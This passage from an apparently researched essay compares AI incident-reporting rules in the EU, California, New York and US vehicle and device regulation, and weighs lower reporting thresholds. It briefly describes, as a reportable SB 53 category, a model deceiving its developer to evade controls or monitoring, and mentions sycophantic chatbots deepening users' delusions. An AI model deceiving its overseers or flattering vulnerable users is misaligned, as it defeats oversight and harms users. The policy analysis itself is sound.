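A separate duty covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumably including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the amendments did not delay it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the reporting template. Companies have between two and 15 days to report an incident, depending on the harm. They must then send an update every four weeks until they resolve the incident and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The template includes serious harm to mental health, which matters for chatbots that people turn to in a crisis.

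### Catastrophe thresholds in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, cover developers of frontier models, which are trained with exceptionally large amounts of computing power. Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York amended its law to be similar to California's, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days.

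SB 53 covers four kinds of incident. The first two are death or injury resulting from the developer's loss of control of a model and death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

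A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A chatbot that wastes 10 million minutes of its users' time a day does about $3.3 million of harm a day if their time is worth $20 an hour, and the total passes $1 billion after 300 days. This moderate side effect would still not count as catastrophic, because lost time is not property damage and no single incident causes the loss.

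### Vehicles and medical devices in the United States

US regulators apply two kinds of rule to self-driving cars. NHTSA's 2021 standing order, as revised in 2025, requires companies to report crashes, within five days if, for example, someone dies or needs hospital treatment. The order does not cover a car that blocks a street without hitting anything. Under the recall rules, a manufacturer must notify NHTSA within five working days of deciding that a vehicle has a safety defect, even if no one has been hurt. Waymo therefore filed a report about how its cars behaved around school buses, although they had not hit a child beside one.

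The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical devices. Manufacturers must report within 30 days if a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths and serious injuries.

These rules suit a device that breaks better than one whose accuracy slowly declines. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It asked which measures people use, how they detect a decline, what should trigger a response and how clinicians' interaction with a device affects the results. The request creates no new duty, but it addresses the kind of problem the Polish colonoscopy study raised.

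### Five side effects measured against the rules

| Side effect | EU AI Act | California and New York AI laws | US rules for vehicles and medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Doubtful: only if it seriously harmed someone | No | Not covered |
| Verbal tic | No | No | Not covered |
| Degraded answers | Usually no; doubtful inside a high-risk system | No | Only if they affect a regulated device |
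| Blocked street | No: road vehicles fall outside Articles 72 and 73 | No | No as a crash; doubtful as a defect; yes for long stops in California |
| Doctor's lost skill | No, unless it breaches fundamental rights | No | Doubtful, probably no |

The goblin metaphors are the easiest case. They caused no harm that these laws recognise, though the Commission's draft might count them as an incident because the behaviour was unexpected.

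It is unclear whether flattery must be reported, because it may severely harm a few people. If a sycophantic model deepened a user's delusions until the user needed hospital care, its developer might have to report serious harm to mental health. The developer would first have to learn of the case and find it reasonably likely that the model contributed, which is hard to judge if the user was already ill. The report would then cover that one user and might not mention the millions of others the model had flattered.

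Degraded answers from Claude Code mostly waste programmers' time and money. Monitoring and reporting are harder when a customer has built a high-risk product, such as a hiring tool, on a model that later gets worse. As the tool's provider, the customer may have to report any serious harm, but it may not know that the model has changed. The model's developer may know about the fault without knowing that anyone uses the model for hiring.

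The clearest duty to report blocked streets comes from California, where Waymo regularly reports how often its cars stop for two minutes or more. Long stops could also be a safety defect under federal law if they create an unreasonable risk, as they plausibly do when they delay firefighters.

A doctor's loss of skill is hard to fit into any rule about incidents. In the Polish study, detection without AI fell by six percentage points. If the tool caused the drop, about six more patients in every hundred left without the doctor finding an adenoma, and nobody could identify which ones. The tool was switched off during those examinations, so it had not malfunctioned, and a manufacturer could argue that it had contributed nothing. The EU's AI Act adds little, because for medical devices it requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights and leaves other harm to the medical device rules.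 Rao and colleagues say more generally that harm is hard to capture in incident reports when it is spread over thousands of people and may be invisible in any one of them.

### Collections built on news stories

Several organisations collect incidents although no law requires them to. The AI Incident Database has been public since 2020 and held more than a thousand incidents by 2025. Anyone can submit a case, usually with a link to a news story, and editors decide whether to add it. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers news reports automatically. MIT's AI Incident Tracker classifies entries from the AI Incident Database, so the two are not independent. Each collection has its own criteria, which makes their totals hard to compare. The European Commission wants its incident reporting to align with the OECD's monitor and the OECD's common reporting framework, which could eventually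 make comparison easier.

The University of Massachusetts repository is the only one of these designed specifically for side effects. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar describe it in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*. They collected cases from scientific reports and news articles, recorded the setting, effect, place and date of each, and invited the public to submit more through an online form. They wanted researchers to be able to test their methods on realistic problems instead of toy examples. The repository dates from 2020, before ChatGPT, and the paper leaves the side effects of recommender and decision-support systems to future research.

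Such a collection can't measure how often a problem occurs, as one of the paper's examples shows. The paper lists a single event in Florida, in which a robot vacuum cleaner ran over animal faeces and smeared them around the house. But the headline of the cited news article quotes the manufacturer as saying "we see this a lot".

News coverage also makes problems look more serious than they usually are. Suppose AI systems cause 10,000 mild problems and 100 serious ones in a year, and journalists report 1% of the mild ones and half of the serious ones. A database built on their stories will contain 100 mild cases and 50 serious ones, so a third of its entries will be serious, although only about 1% of all the problems were. If newspapers hire more technology reporters the following year, the number of entries will rise even if the systems have not changed.

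These collections are still useful as lists of things that can go wrong. A developer who reads about Waymo cars honking at each other may think to test what happens when many copies of its own robot share a building. One well-described case is enough for this purpose, even if the collection isn't representative.

### Whether to lower the thresholds

The main argument for reporting milder effects is that nobody can know at first how severe they will become. Waymo's school-bus problem began as a series of traffic violations without injuries, and a regulator that hears about the first few can ask questions before a child is hurt. Reports could also help other developers. A company that plans to reward its model for being playful would benefit from knowing how references to goblins spread in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI published that account only after outsiders had found the instruction about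 goblins.

Voluntary disclosure also favours side effects that a company can admit with little risk, such as a funny habit it has already fixed, over those that could hurt the company much more, such as a chatbot that may be making people lonelier.

Reports of side effects take time to write and to read. OpenAI estimated that 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. If the company had to report each case and an official spent five minutes on each report, the reading would take 100,000 hours a week, or the full-time work of 2,500 people. Many of the reports could be false alarms, and the few that needed urgent attention would be hard to find.

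Privacy is another objection. A useful report about emotional reliance might have to describe what someone told a chatbot during a personal crisis. Removing the person's name may not be enough to protect them. Researchers cited by Rao and colleagues point out that the times and details of an AI agent's activities could help an outsider identify its user.

Lower reporting thresholds could even reduce what companies know, because a company that must report whatever it finds has a reason not to look, particularly for effects that no outsider would notice. A law would have to require companies to measure side effects as well as report them, and regulators would need some way to check that companies had measured them properly.

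Most of the objections about cost and privacy apply to reports of individual cases. They are much weaker against reporting rates, such as the share of replies that flatter the user or the number of long stops per thousand miles, because one figure a month takes little time to read and reveals nothing about any particular person. Article 88 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation already has a similar rule, which requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in non-serious incidents or expected side effects if it could significantly affect the balance of a device's benefits and risks.

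A similar rule for chatbots would need a stricter statistical test than usual, because a company that checked hundreds of behaviours every week would otherwise report many increases due to chance. The regulator would also have to set fixed definitions of the behaviours, because a company could lower its reported rate of flattery by changing the grader.

Rates are also more useful when outsiders can see them. As long as Waymo keeps its regular reports of long stops confidential, a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis can't use them to estimate how often the cars would block its streets.
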